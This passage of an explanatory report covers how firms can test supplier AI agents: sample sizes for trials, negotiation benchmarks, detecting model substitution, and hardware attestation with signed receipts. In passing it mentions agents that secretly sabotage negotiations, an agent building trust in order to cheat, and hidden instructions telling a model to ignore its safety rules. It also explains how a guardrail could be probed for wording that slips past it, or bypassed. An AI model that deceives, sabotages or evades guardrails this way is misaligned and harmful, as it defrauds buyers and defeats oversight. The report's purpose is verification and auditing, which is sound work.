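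An unrepresentative sample can be more misleading. Suppose a tenth of the real letters are handwritten but the trial included only typed ones. After 300 clean results, the failure rate on typed letters is probably below 1%, but the agent could be getting every handwritten letter wrong, which would put the overall failure rate near 11%. Even if the trial had included 30 handwritten letters and the agent had processed them all correctly, the upper bound on the failure rate for handwritten letters would still be 9.5%. A rare but expensive kind of task may need its own sample of several hundred.

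Correlation also matters when several agents handle the same work in sequence. The earlier figure of 61% for three agents that are each right 85% of the time assumes that their errors are independent (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). On that assumption, each agent would have to be right about 95% of the time for the chain to be right 85% of the time. If all three agents fail on the same documents, the chain is right 85% of the time, and if their failures never coincide, it is right only 55% of the time. Tests of each agent alone can't show how often their failures coincide, so the firm should test the whole chain, from the original letter to the final payment.

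The same uncertainty affects second opinions. If three agents that are each right 85% of the time vote on an answer, the majority is right about 94% of the time when their errors are independent, but still only 85% when they all fail on the same inputs. Mittal expects agents with similar training data and instructions to fail together, so a firm shouldn't treat agreement between two suppliers' agents as strong evidence until it has measured how often they are wrong on the same tasks.

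### Practice negotiations

The price an agent negotiates doesn't show by itself how well the agent did. Whether $18,000 is a good price for servers, for example, depends on the lowest price the seller would have taken. Testers can solve this by having the agent negotiate with a practice counterpart whose limit they know. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called TERMS-Bench, in which the agent haggles over a single price with a simulated buyer or seller. Fixed rules with some randomness determine the simulated side's offers, and a language model only puts them into words. The tester can therefore calculate how much of the available gain the agent won, from 0 if the agreed price is at the agent's own limit to 1 if it is at the other side's.

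The simulated counterpart comes in six types. Four differ in whether their tone reveals their bargaining stance and in how strongly their offers respond to the agent's recent moves. The fifth is erratic, and the sixth plays hardball. Each of 13 models negotiated 1,800 times, 100 times with each type in each of three situations. In one situation, no price suited both sides. The models played buyer and seller equally often, and each side opened half the time.

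The rate of agreement was a poor measure of skill. All but one of the models closed more than 90% of the possible deals, but their share of the gain ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed the most deals, at 99.9%, and won the smallest share in that group. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, which closed about half the deals and won 0.19 of the gain overall. When no workable price existed, the models almost never agreed to a deal.

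Most models did worst against the hardball counterpart, so a trial against a polite one is likely to overstate their ability. They also did slightly worse when the counterpart's tone carried real information about its stance. Zhang and colleagues think warm language led the agents to concede too much and pressure disrupted their negotiating.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models act as both buyer and seller, negotiating the quantity and total payment for a wholesale order. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. In the baseline experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated against a copy of themselves. Liang and Xu varied the level of demand, which side made the first offer, and how much value each side lost with every round of delay. Each model negotiated 15 times under each of the 16 resulting conditions, for a total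 of 2,160 negotiations. Further experiments brought the total to 9,840.

This study supports a pass-or-fail check on whether an agent accepts deals that lose money. Both agents had instructions to reject such deals. The three most capable models never accepted one, the middle three did in 0.6% of negotiations, and the weakest three did in 19.2%. GPT-4o-mini was the worst, at 36.2%. A purchasing system can catch these deals with simple arithmetic before anyone signs.

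### What moves the result

Bargaining results depend heavily on both the model and its opponent. When each model faced its own copy, the buyer's share of the gain ranged from 38% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max's high share as a buyer was largely due to its weakness as a seller. It kept only 34% of the gain when selling to GPT-5.2 and 21% when selling to Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's share as a buyer rose from 38% against itself to 52% against the smaller GPT-5 mini. A company that practises against a copy of its own agent could badly misjudge how it will do against another company's agent.

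Liang and Xu also paired the top models of the three companies and swapped which one was selling. The buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the pair.

Buyers got 54.1% of the gain when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did, so it made little difference who opened. The size of the opening offer may still matter. In the car negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues ran at Salesforce, the two sides had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. Across 123 agreements to buy a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price that either side named and was only weakly related to how much the buyer or the seller cared about price. A firm running a trial should therefore use a range of opening prices, or the results may mainly reflect its own first offer.

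An agent's instructions can matter more than all of this. In Liang and Xu's baseline, buyers won 40% of the gain when delay cost them a lot and the seller little, and 71% when the costs were reversed. Both agents knew both costs. A firm writes its cost of delay into its agent's instructions, so the stated figure may differ from the real one. Allowing only numerical offers, with no free text, raised GPT-5 mini buyers' share of the gain from 42% to 51% but had no detectable effect on five of the nine models.

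Sellers made especially poor use of information about the other side. Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations in each condition. When they told only the seller what the buyer valued, the seller used the information to please the buyer, whose average score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the seller's fell by 0.044. An agent's offers are also better evidence of how well it negotiates than its account of its strategy. In another experiment, both agents had to state what they would give up and what they wanted in return before each offer. Their plans sounded sensible, but the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient.

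Some of these patterns changed with the model. In the main experiment, which used Qwen3-235B, buyers tended to hold back whatever they thought the seller wanted. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, buyers were accommodating instead.

Even a setting within one model can change the outcome. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied negotiations among five parties in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*. The rate of agreements in which some party accepted less than its own minimum was 14.7% with GPT-5.4 Mini's reasoning mode on and 67.8% with it off. The trial agreement should therefore record the model's settings along with its name.

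### How far one deal predicts the next

A single practice deal is a poor predictor of the next one. The confidence intervals in TERMS-Bench imply that an agent's share of the gain in a single negotiation typically differed from its average by about 0.25. That is larger than the difference between Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 0.69, and GPT-5.4, which averaged 0.53. If each had negotiated once, GPT-5.4 would have come out ahead about one time in three. A firm would need about 25 negotiations to estimate an agent's average to within about 0.10, and about 40 with each of these two models to reliably tell them apart. Giving both agents the same scenarios, as Zhang and colleagues did, should reduce that number.

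Liang and Xu's results are hard to predict too. The level of demand, who proposed first, the cost of delay and the model's capability tier together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. The rest came from differences between companies' models, combinations of factors and chance.

Averages over many negotiations are much steadier. Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five bargaining styles, such as opening high and holding firm or accepting early, and no model changed style when it met a different type of counterpart. When they replaced the invented prices with real ones from Amazon, the ranking of 11 models stayed almost the same (the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means an identical order). So a well-designed trial can show how an agent tends to bargain, but not what it will get in the next deal.

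These experiments used made-up deals and mostly general-purpose models with simple instructions, whereas a supplier's sales agent may have price databases, approval rules and a person to consult. Liang and Xu recommend simulating a negotiation between the specific agents before delegating the real one, and repeating the simulation when a provider updates its model. The company buying servers could ask the supplier to run its sales agent with a made-up price limit and reveal the limit afterwards. The company could then calculate the share it won.

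### Starting with small real deals

A small order tests things that a practice run leaves out, such as whether the goods arrive and whether the invoice matches the agreement. The firm can also check the results with its own bank and warehouse, so it doesn't depend on the agent's report.

That evidence builds slowly. After 30 clean orders, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. If each order is worth $500 and a failure loses all of it, the expected loss is at most about $48 an order, which many firms could accept. At the same rate, the expected loss on a $20,000 order would be up to $1,900. That calculation assumes that large orders fail no more often than small ones, which would be false for an agent that is building up trust in order to cheat.

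The firm should decide in advance how a supplier's record will change its dealings with that supplier. In experiments by Sarker and colleagues, the same five agents negotiated over a series of projects, and one of them secretly tried to make every negotiation fail. The others identified it within a few negotiations, but this raised the rate of agreement, by up to 23 percentage points, only when their instructions explained how to use what they had learned. A purchasing agent could similarly identify a supplier as unreliable and keep ordering as before. A written rule prevents this. For example, it could raise the order limit after a set number of clean deliveries and cut it after any unexplained failure.

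### Getting permission

Sending ordinary questions to a public sales agent is normally just using the service, but planting instructions, forging error messages or sending thousands of requests may breach its terms of use. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act in Britain also prohibit unauthorised access to computers. A tester who plants an instruction that makes a live agent reveal another customer's records could be breaking these laws, even if the tester only wanted to see whether it would work. The supplier's consent may not be enough, because the supplier often rents its model from another company that has its own rules about attempts to defeat safeguards.

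A short trial agreement can deal with most of this. It should list the systems the firm may test, the kinds of attack it may try, the number of requests it may send, and the dates of the trial. It should also give a contact in case something breaks and require the firm to stop if it reaches other customers' data. Where possible, the supplier should provide a separate copy of the service with invented customers, although the firm then needs some assurance that the agent in the copy matches the live one.

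The agreement should also cover data. Real medical letters are just as confidential in a trial as in normal use, so the insurer should remove identifying details or write realistic substitutes. The agreement should specify how long the supplier can keep the letters and whether it can use them to improve its agent. If the agreement allows that, the insurer can't fairly test the agent with the same letters again. The supplier will want similar limits on who sees the results.

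Finally, the two sides need to agree whether practice commitments bind them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A practice order for 500 servers could therefore lead to a real dispute. The agreement can state that nothing said in the trial is an offer or an acceptance, and the firm can remove its agent's power to pay while the trial runs. For small real deals, the agreement should instead say that orders are binding up to a stated amount.

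## Can a firm tell from outside which model an agent runs on?

A firm can often detect that a supplier is using a clearly different model from the one it claims, if the firm can question the model fairly directly and compare its answers with ones known to come from the claimed model. It is much harder to detect a compressed version of the claimed model, or a substitute that handles only some requests.

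The question matters because a supplier can change the model after a trial. If the agent gets 300 letters right and the supplier switches models the following week, the insurer has not tested the new model.

### Why the model changes

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one claimed or tested. Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour after the test, usually because of an update to its model or configuration. Some substitution is innocent. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may divert requests to a less busy version of a model when demand is high. A provider may also compress a model by storing its weights, the numbers that make it up, less precisely. This saves memory and money, but it is dishonest if the provider still bills for the full version. The clearest fraud is charging for a large model and serving a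 small one.

Faults can have the same effect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and blocked the most likely next words, so that some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. It also cites companies whose versions of Kimi K2, an open model, were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version in how they used tools.

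A supplier may not know which model its agent runs on. Many suppliers rent models from other companies, sometimes through a reseller, so a supplier can honestly name the model it pays for when the agent is running on a different one.

### The audit of unofficial resellers

Unofficial resellers offer access to well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell it. Researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, and the University of Waterloo reported finding 17 such services, which had been used in 187 academic papers (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, *Real Money, Fake Models*, March 2026). They tested eight models at each of three popular services, or 24 endpoints in all (an endpoint is one model at one service).

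Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint check with LLMmap, a tool that asks a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models' answers. Three more matched the right model, but only loosely. At two of the services, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of those services charged the official GPT-5 price.

Some of these failures may be false alarms. When the researchers tried LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of genuine endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. But *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine endpoints. If all 24 reseller endpoints had been genuine, a 3% false-alarm rate would have produced about one false alarm, and a rate of 5 in 16 about seven or eight.

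The GPT-5 result looks especially doubtful. Those two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model as small as GLM-4-9B seems very unlikely to score that high, since the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B scored 3% on the same competition. The services may have mixed several models, or the fingerprint may have matched the wrong one.

The fall in accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash is more convincing. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, it scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet its fingerprint matched at all three. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model but cut back its reasoning to save money.

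A fingerprint match shows only that, during the test, the answers resembled the claimed model's more than those of any other model in the library. It doesn't show that the model is running at full strength, that it handles every request, or that the supplier will still be using it next week. A close imitation could also match. A mismatch shows that something differs, but not what the supplier is running instead or whether it meant to deceive.

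The price of an endpoint didn't predict how much accuracy it lost. The researchers recommend repeating a few fingerprint questions every day or every few thousand requests. Their figures cover three services in a market with little oversight, so they are weak evidence about suppliers that buy directly from a model's developer.

### Fingerprinting with chosen questions

An agent's answer when asked which model it runs on is weak evidence. Cai and colleagues found that models usually gave only their family name and developer, not their size or whether someone had compressed them. One line of instructions could often make a model name a different model as itself.

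Better questions get answers that differ between models but stay the same for any one model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMmap can tell 42 model versions apart with eight questions, though the CISPA researchers advise using at least 24. The tester needs only text answers, but somebody must already have built the library.

Fang and colleagues use factual questions at the edge of what the claimed model knows. A model often repeats the same answer to such questions, right or wrong, while other models give different ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they kept 224 questions with numerical answers. When they put the questions to the reference service again, 1.3% of the answers changed. Because that figure could be low by chance, the test assumes that the true rate could be as high as about 4.4%. It flags an endpoint if a 4.4% rate would produce as many differences from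 the reference answers less than 5% of the time. With 224 questions, the threshold is about 16 differences. One reseller's endpoint differed on 13% of the questions and another's on 44%.

Across 16 models, this method caught all 155 substitutions that a provider might plausibly make to save money or effort, and it flagged none of the genuine endpoints. It also flagged 7 of 28 reseller endpoints, two of them close to the threshold. The reference answers can come from the official service, so the method works on models whose weights are secret.

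Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, test a model by asking it for random numbers, because models differ in which numbers they tend to produce. Their method, IRIS, first runs a pilot on known models to work out how many queries a check will need. It can then estimate what share of requests went to a substitute model. When that share was 30%, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, counting only pairs of models that the pilot had shown it could tell apart. IRIS also flagged a difference between providers in 14 of 15 pairs that served the same model, because their compression or serving software differed. A firm whose check flags a difference should therefore ask the supplier how it runs the model before alleging a swap.

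### Comparing the pattern of answers

A tester can also ask ordinary questions and compare the overall pattern of the answers with the genuine model's. Model Equality Testing, devised by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, collects several answers to each question from both the supplier and the genuine model. It measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same character. The difference between the two sets is

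similarity within the supplier's answers + similarity within the genuine answers − 2 × similarity between the sets,

where each similarity is an average over pairs of answers. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates. The supplier fails if the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. Wang and colleagues report that this test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama, Meta's open model.

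The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per question from the supplier. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked the supplier 100 everyday questions and generated 100 answers to each on their own copy of the model. They scored every answer by how unlikely that copy was to produce its words, then noted where the supplier's answer ranked among the 100, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. If the supplier runs the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the 100 ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together, the supplier is running a different model or running it differently. The tester needs the model's weights, which rules out closed models such as Claude.

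### Compression, partial substitution and honest variation

Most of these methods fail to detect subtle changes to a model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from the text of a version compressed to 8 bits per weight, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. Similar classifiers had been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. The rank-based test also mostly missed 8-bit compression, although it did better at 4 bits.

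Failing to detect that kind of compression may do a buyer little harm. In the same study, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge in its full version and 77.8% when compressed. The smaller Llama 3 8B had a larger drop, from 20% to 15% on a mathematics test. The insurer could rerun its known-answer tasks to check whether compression matters for its own letters.

Partial substitution is a bigger problem, because the substitute may be much worse than the model the firm tested. If a supplier sends a random 10% of requests to a cheaper model, there is a 43% chance that all eight of a tester's questions will reach the genuine one. Asking more questions makes it likelier that some will reach the substitute, but the genuine answers still dilute the evidence. When a substitute handled 20% of requests, Cai and colleagues found that the distribution test flagged the provider about 5%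 of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one.

Honest providers also choose different levels of randomness, repetition penalties and default instructions, and each choice changes the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated the older tests to tolerate this variation. With 200 requests, neither the distribution test nor the rank-based test then caught any cases of 10% substitution.

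The company's own method first adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, then counts the answers that still look very unlikely for the claimed model. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and wrongly flagged endpoints that were running the claimed model at most 6.9% of the time. But in one setting it never detected the previous release of the same model.

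Long conversations cause false alarms too, because a model's response patterns change as the conversation grows. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) set the threshold for a random-number test using fresh chats, and the test then flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of long chats. The remedy is to send the same conversation to the official model and compare replies, which took 16 extra calls and cost about $0.45. A company negotiating with a supplier's sales agent over several days couldn't do this on its own, because it doesn't see the instructions the agent's model was given.

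### Re-running outputs on a trusted copy

A tester could also run the same request on a trusted copy of the model and compare the outputs. But an honest counterparty can fail a test that requires an exact match, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer kept only three digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, but adding 0.4 to 0.4 first and then adding 100 would give 101. A busy server handles requests in groups, and the size of the group can change the order of the sums. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the text then diverges.

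Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same request on the same software produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the most likely next word. Their method, DiFR, published in November 2025, measures how far each choice differs from what a trusted copy of the model would have chosen.

A model gives a score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the sampling method they study, the software adds random noise and picks the token with the highest total:

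total = model's score + temperature × noise.

The temperature controls how random the choice is, and a starting number called a seed determines the noise. If the supplier and the tester use the same seed, the noise is identical, so any difference between their results must come from the model's scores or from how the supplier sampled from them.

The tester then runs the supplier's whole output through the trusted copy in one pass. The copy evaluates each token based on the supplier's preceding text, so an early difference doesn't spoil later comparisons. For each token, the tester subtracts the total for the supplier's token from the highest total. The gap is zero if the supplier's token has the highest total. Suppose the copy gives "approve" a total of 8.31 and "decline" 8.30, and the supplier's output has "decline". Rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01, but it probably wouldn't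 explain a gap of 4.

The tester limits the effect of extreme gaps, averages over many tokens and compares the result with the range that honest setups produce on different hardware. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens from honest setups matched exactly. DiFR detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about a page of text. Subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. One model varied so much between types of hardware that the standard score couldn't reliably detect a small change in temperature.

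| Method | What the tester compares with | Size of one check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions (LLMmap) | A library of known models' answers | 8 questions, or at least 24 on the CISPA researchers' advice |
| Questions at the edge of knowledge | The official service | About 100 to 700 questions, costing at most $0.67 |
| Distribution test | Answers from the genuine model | 100 answers in Zhu and colleagues' comparison: 10 questions, 10 times each |
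| Rank-based uniformity test | A local copy of the model | 100 answers, plus 10,000 generated locally |
| *API-TAIL* | A local copy of the model | 200 answers, costing under $0.16 plus 2 to 8 minutes of computing |
| DiFR | A local copy, the full input and usually the seed | About 300 to 5,000 tokens of output |

With an open model, a customer can already spot-check a provider by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the sampling noise and so the need to share a seed. But the provider could serve those requests properly and cheat on the rest. With a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts with the weights can re-run requests to check them.

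An agent adds another obstacle because the insurer sees only the letter that goes in and the record that comes out, while the model's input also includes the supplier's instructions and perhaps the results of several tools. The supplier would have to log the full input and seed for every call to the model and hand over a sample that the insurer picks at random. A supplier that wants to keep its instructions secret may refuse. Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs are meant to provide evidence without that disclosure.

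### When the model stays the same but the agent changes

Even a perfect test of the model wouldn't cover the rest of the agent, such as its instructions and tools. Suppose the supplier has instructed the agent to leave a bank account number blank if it can't read it, and then changes the instruction to "give your best guess". The insurer would start paying strangers, even though the model is still the one it tested. Giving the agent a new tool could do as much damage.

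Some tests are designed to be unaffected by changes to an agent's instructions. Fang and colleagues tried their factual questions under six setups, with instructions for roles such as customer support and medical triage, and the method still detected every model substitution with no false alarms. Because the method works the same way under different instructions, a firm can't use it to detect new ones.

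Other tests can mistake added instructions for a change of model. When Wang and colleagues added instructions to genuine models, the distribution test wrongly reported a substitution 67% of the time and the rank-based test 53% of the time. They reduced the false-alarm rate to 7% by looking at which tool a model picks when several would do the same job, such as three calendar tools with different names. Their main test used 20 such choices, repeated 50 times each, and distinguished all 630 pairs of models they tried. But the tester has to control which tools the model is offered, which is unlikely to be possible with a finished sales agent.

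Sensitivity to instructions can be useful if the firm wants to know whether anything has changed. Zhu and colleagues readily detected hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules. But those instructions affected answers to everyday questions, whereas an instruction about unreadable account numbers would probably show up only when the agent received such a number.

The insurer therefore needs to keep testing the agent's work as well as its model. It could require notice of any change to the model, instructions or tools, and hold back some known-answer letters, including hard cases, to run at intervals. If the failure rate rose to 5%, a batch of 60 letters would almost always include at least one failure. But 45% of batches would include one even if the rate were still 1%, so after a single failure the insurer should run more letters before accusing the supplier of changing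 anything.

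## What do hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs guarantee?

Hardware attestation gives strong evidence of which software a supplier's computer loaded, provided nobody has tampered with the chips. A zero-knowledge proof gives evidence that an answer came from a particular set of model weights, regardless of the hardware, but it takes far more computing to produce. Either can work without revealing the supplier's weights or instructions. Neither shows that the agent does its job well. Buyers can use them mainly to check that the agent they are dealing with is the one they tested.

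### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that keeps data private and can report which code it loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that even the computer's operating system can't read a TEE's memory and that debugging tools don't work inside it.

Remote attestation is a signed hardware report that lets a distant party check which code is running in a TEE. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. If the insurer's supplier ran its agent in a TEE, the check would go like this:

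1. The supplier starts the software, and the hardware hashes each piece as it loads, from the firmware up to the application. The resulting hashes are the measurement.
2. The software creates a pair of encryption keys inside the TEE. The private key never leaves it.
3. The insurer sends a random number, so that the supplier can't reply with an old report.
4. The hardware puts the measurement, the public key and the random number into a report and signs it, using a key that traces back to the chip's maker.
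5. The insurer checks the signature, and also checks that the TEE isn't in debugging mode and that its firmware is up to date.
6. The insurer compares the measurement with the value it expects. If they match, it encrypts its letters with the public key, so that only software inside that TEE can read them.

If the source code is public and always builds into exactly the same file, the insurer or an expert it trusts can build the software and calculate the expected measurement. If the code is secret, the insurer can record the measurement during its own trial. A later match then shows that the supplier has loaded the same code that got 300 letters right, although the insurer has never seen it. The expected measurement could also come from an audit run inside a TEE, as *Attestable Audits* by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposes.

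A changed measurement doesn't show whether the change matters, because a routine security patch alters it just as a new model would. If a supplier updates its software every week, the insurer would have to retest every week unless the two sides agree on who approves new versions and how quickly.

### What suppliers offer now

Some companies already sell models with this check built in. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how the model developer provides it to customers who rent an encrypted deployment. The customer runs a small program called a proxy on its own computers. Before any data leaves, the proxy obtains evidence about the main processor and the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of a model's arithmetic. The proxy does not connect if any of the evidence differs from the expected values.

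On AMD processors, the proxy checks the processor's evidence itself and uses an Nvidia service to check the GPU. On Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes. Cohere publishes the expected measurements in signed releases, along with source code that outsiders can rebuild. Every answer comes with a certificate that the customer's software can check automatically.

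A customer therefore doesn't have to rely on Cohere's claim about which code is running, but it still has to trust the chip makers and the code itself, which handles the customer's data in readable form. Unless somebody independent reads the source and rebuilds it, a match shows only that Cohere is running the code it published. The measurements cover the firmware, the core of the operating system, the software that runs the model and the rules for loading it, but Cohere doesn't list the weights separately. A customer worried about model substitution should ask how the measured software checks the weights it loads.

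An outsider can't check a server's attestation report without knowing the expected values, so it matters whether the operator publishes them. Google's Private AI Compute gives a server its credentials only after comparing the server's report with internal reference values, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an August 2026 review by the IT company noze.

### Receipts for individual answers

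An attestation report usually describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) at startup and does not cover any particular answer. Attested inference is model output accompanied by evidence, such as a signed receipt, that a stated model or program produced it.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard format for receipts. The July 2026 version is an individual Internet-Draft, a document that one person submitted for discussion. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has not adopted it. The draft expires on 6 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

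For each request, software in the TEE fills in a receipt and signs it. A receipt has 16 compulsory fields and two optional ones. The most useful to a buyer are these:

| Field | What the insurer can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the request | Whether it matches the letter the insurer sent | Whether the model received the letter unchanged |
| Hash of the response | Whether it matches the record the insurer got back | Whether the model produced that record from that letter |
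| Hash of the model | Whether it matches the files of a known model | Whether the software loaded those files, and whether it compressed them |
| Hash of the attestation report | Whether a genuine TEE created the key that signed the receipt | When the software produced this answer, since the report usually dates from startup |
| Random number (optional) | Whether the receipt answers the insurer's own request | Whether the receipt is fresh, if the reader is an auditor who didn't choose the number |

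Most of the gaps in the last column close if someone trustworthy has examined the measured code and found that it fills in the fields truthfully. Without that examination, a program could load a small model and write a large model's hash on every receipt, and the signature would still be valid.

The format works better for a single model call than for an agent. An agent might call its model ten times to process one letter, and the draft has no way to link the ten receipts. It also hashes each request as one block, so if the supplier's software adds secret instructions to the letter, the insurer can't recalculate the hash or tell whether the instructions have changed since the trial. Tsyrulnikov lists separate hashes for instructions, retrieved documents and tool logs as candidates for a later version.

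The receipt covers the main processor but not the GPU, and it doesn't show whether the supplier has handed over every receipt. It can also reveal a short response. If the agent answers only "approve" or "decline", anyone who obtains the receipt can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing prevents this, but then only people who know the value can check the hash.

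The code implementing the format is still at the demonstration stage and links receipts fully to the hardware only on Amazon's Nitro system. A firm considering the format should look into licensing, because IETF records include a patent disclosure from Tsyrulnikov related to the draft. One competing format, proposed in the August draft *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (2026), is a smaller receipt that relies on the issuer's signing key.

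### What a measurement has to cover

For an agent, the measurement would ideally cover the weights, instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Instructions are the easiest to add. The measured software can hash them and include the hash in the report, so the insurer can tell, without reading the instructions, that they haven't changed. If the supplier replaced "leave the account number blank" with "give your best guess", the hash would change. The software can hash tools the same way if they run inside the TEE.

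An agent's memory is harder to measure because it changes with every job. The supplier could start each job from the same saved memory, or the insurer could accept that the measurement doesn't cover memory. The measurement can also miss permissions. The hashed settings might include a $10,000 limit while the company's separate access system allows $20,000.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested such comparisons in a simulated network of organisations that send requests to one another's agents. The organisation receiving a request compares the calling agent's model, tools and instructions with an approved record. Without any defences, every attempt to swap the caller's model succeeded, while 27% of attempts to replace its instructions failed because some models refused to follow the new ones. With the comparison in place, all attempts of both kinds failed.

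Those results show that a comparison catches changes when the reported values are true. The simulation calculated the hashes in ordinary software, with no TEE, so the results don't show that a dishonest counterparty would report true values. The calling organisation also writes its own approved record, so the organisation receiving the request can tell that an agent differs from what its owner approved, but not whether the approved version is any good. The system checked each request only when it entered the network, not when one agent passed work to another.

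### Proving that a safeguard ran

A supplier can attest one part of an agent and keep the rest private. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (March 2026), Jin, Duan and colleagues do this for a guardrail, which is software that checks an agent's inputs, replies or actions and blocks those that break its rules.

The supplier puts a public guardrail inside a wrapper program and starts the wrapper in a TEE. After the hardware measures the wrapper, the supplier loads its private agent, which the hardware doesn't measure. Every message to or from the agent passes through the wrapper. When a user asks for proof, the TEE signs a report that contains the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. The user can calculate the expected measurement from the public code.

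The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They then altered the guardrail's code, the signed report and the agent's replies, and the check detected the change in all 210 trials. Running in the TEE made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower. In one test, the average reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing a report added about 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 0.005 seconds.

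The server cost 18.5 times as much, mainly because the TEE had to hold all the software in memory and so needed a larger machine. The price rose from about 1 cent an hour to 19 cents, or from roughly $8 a month to $140, which would hardly matter to an insurer's supplier.

Jin and colleagues warn against treating or advertising the result as proof of safety. One of the guardrails they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test, and 41% of the messages it flagged were actually safe. Even with perfect proof that this guardrail ran, nearly half of the unsafe messages would not be blocked. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest supplier can also test messages on its own copy until it finds wording that gets through. And if the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest limiting the private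 part of the agent to written instructions, which can't execute anything on their own.

### Where a hosted model breaks the chain

In that experiment, neither GPT-5.1, the model behind the OpenClaw agent, nor Llama Guard 3 ran inside the TEE. The agent called GPT-5.1 over the internet, as most agents built on closed models do. The wrapper called Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models hosted elsewhere. So the report showed that the wrapper had sent each message to a service offering Llama Guard 3, but not which model replied.

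Measured code can narrow this gap a little. Anyone who reads it can see which service it calls, and the code can check that service's security certificate to rule out an impostor. But the evidence doesn't cover what runs inside the service, so the insurer has to rely on statistical tests from outside or the provider's word to identify the model. The privacy guarantee also ends once the medical letters leave the TEE, because the model's host can read them. The same limits apply to web searches, outside databases and other companies' agents.

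The supplier could run an open model inside the TEE, but it would then be limited to models whose weights it can obtain. Alternatively, the developer of a closed model could offer its own attestation. The agent's measured code could then require a report from the developer's TEE before sending anything, and the insurer would need to check only that the code does this.

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a design involving a model owner, a customer and a cloud company, none of which wants to reveal its secrets to the others. The owner stores the model's weights in encrypted form. A key server releases the decryption key only if the measurement of the trusted execution environment (TEE) matches an approved value. The customer encrypts its data so that only the TEE can read it. According to noze, Anthropic described the work as "just a sketch".

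The design has to extend the protection to the GPU, which is a separate device. Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected mode and can produce their own reports. With other GPUs, the processor's TEE has to take control of the GPU and treat it as part of itself.

In this design, letting the customer verify the software is optional. Without verification, the system can still keep data secret from the cloud company, but the customer has to trust the model owner. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise "confidential computing" without giving customers any evidence of what software it runs. A buyer should ask specifically for the attestation report and the expected measurements.

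### When the counterparty owns the machine

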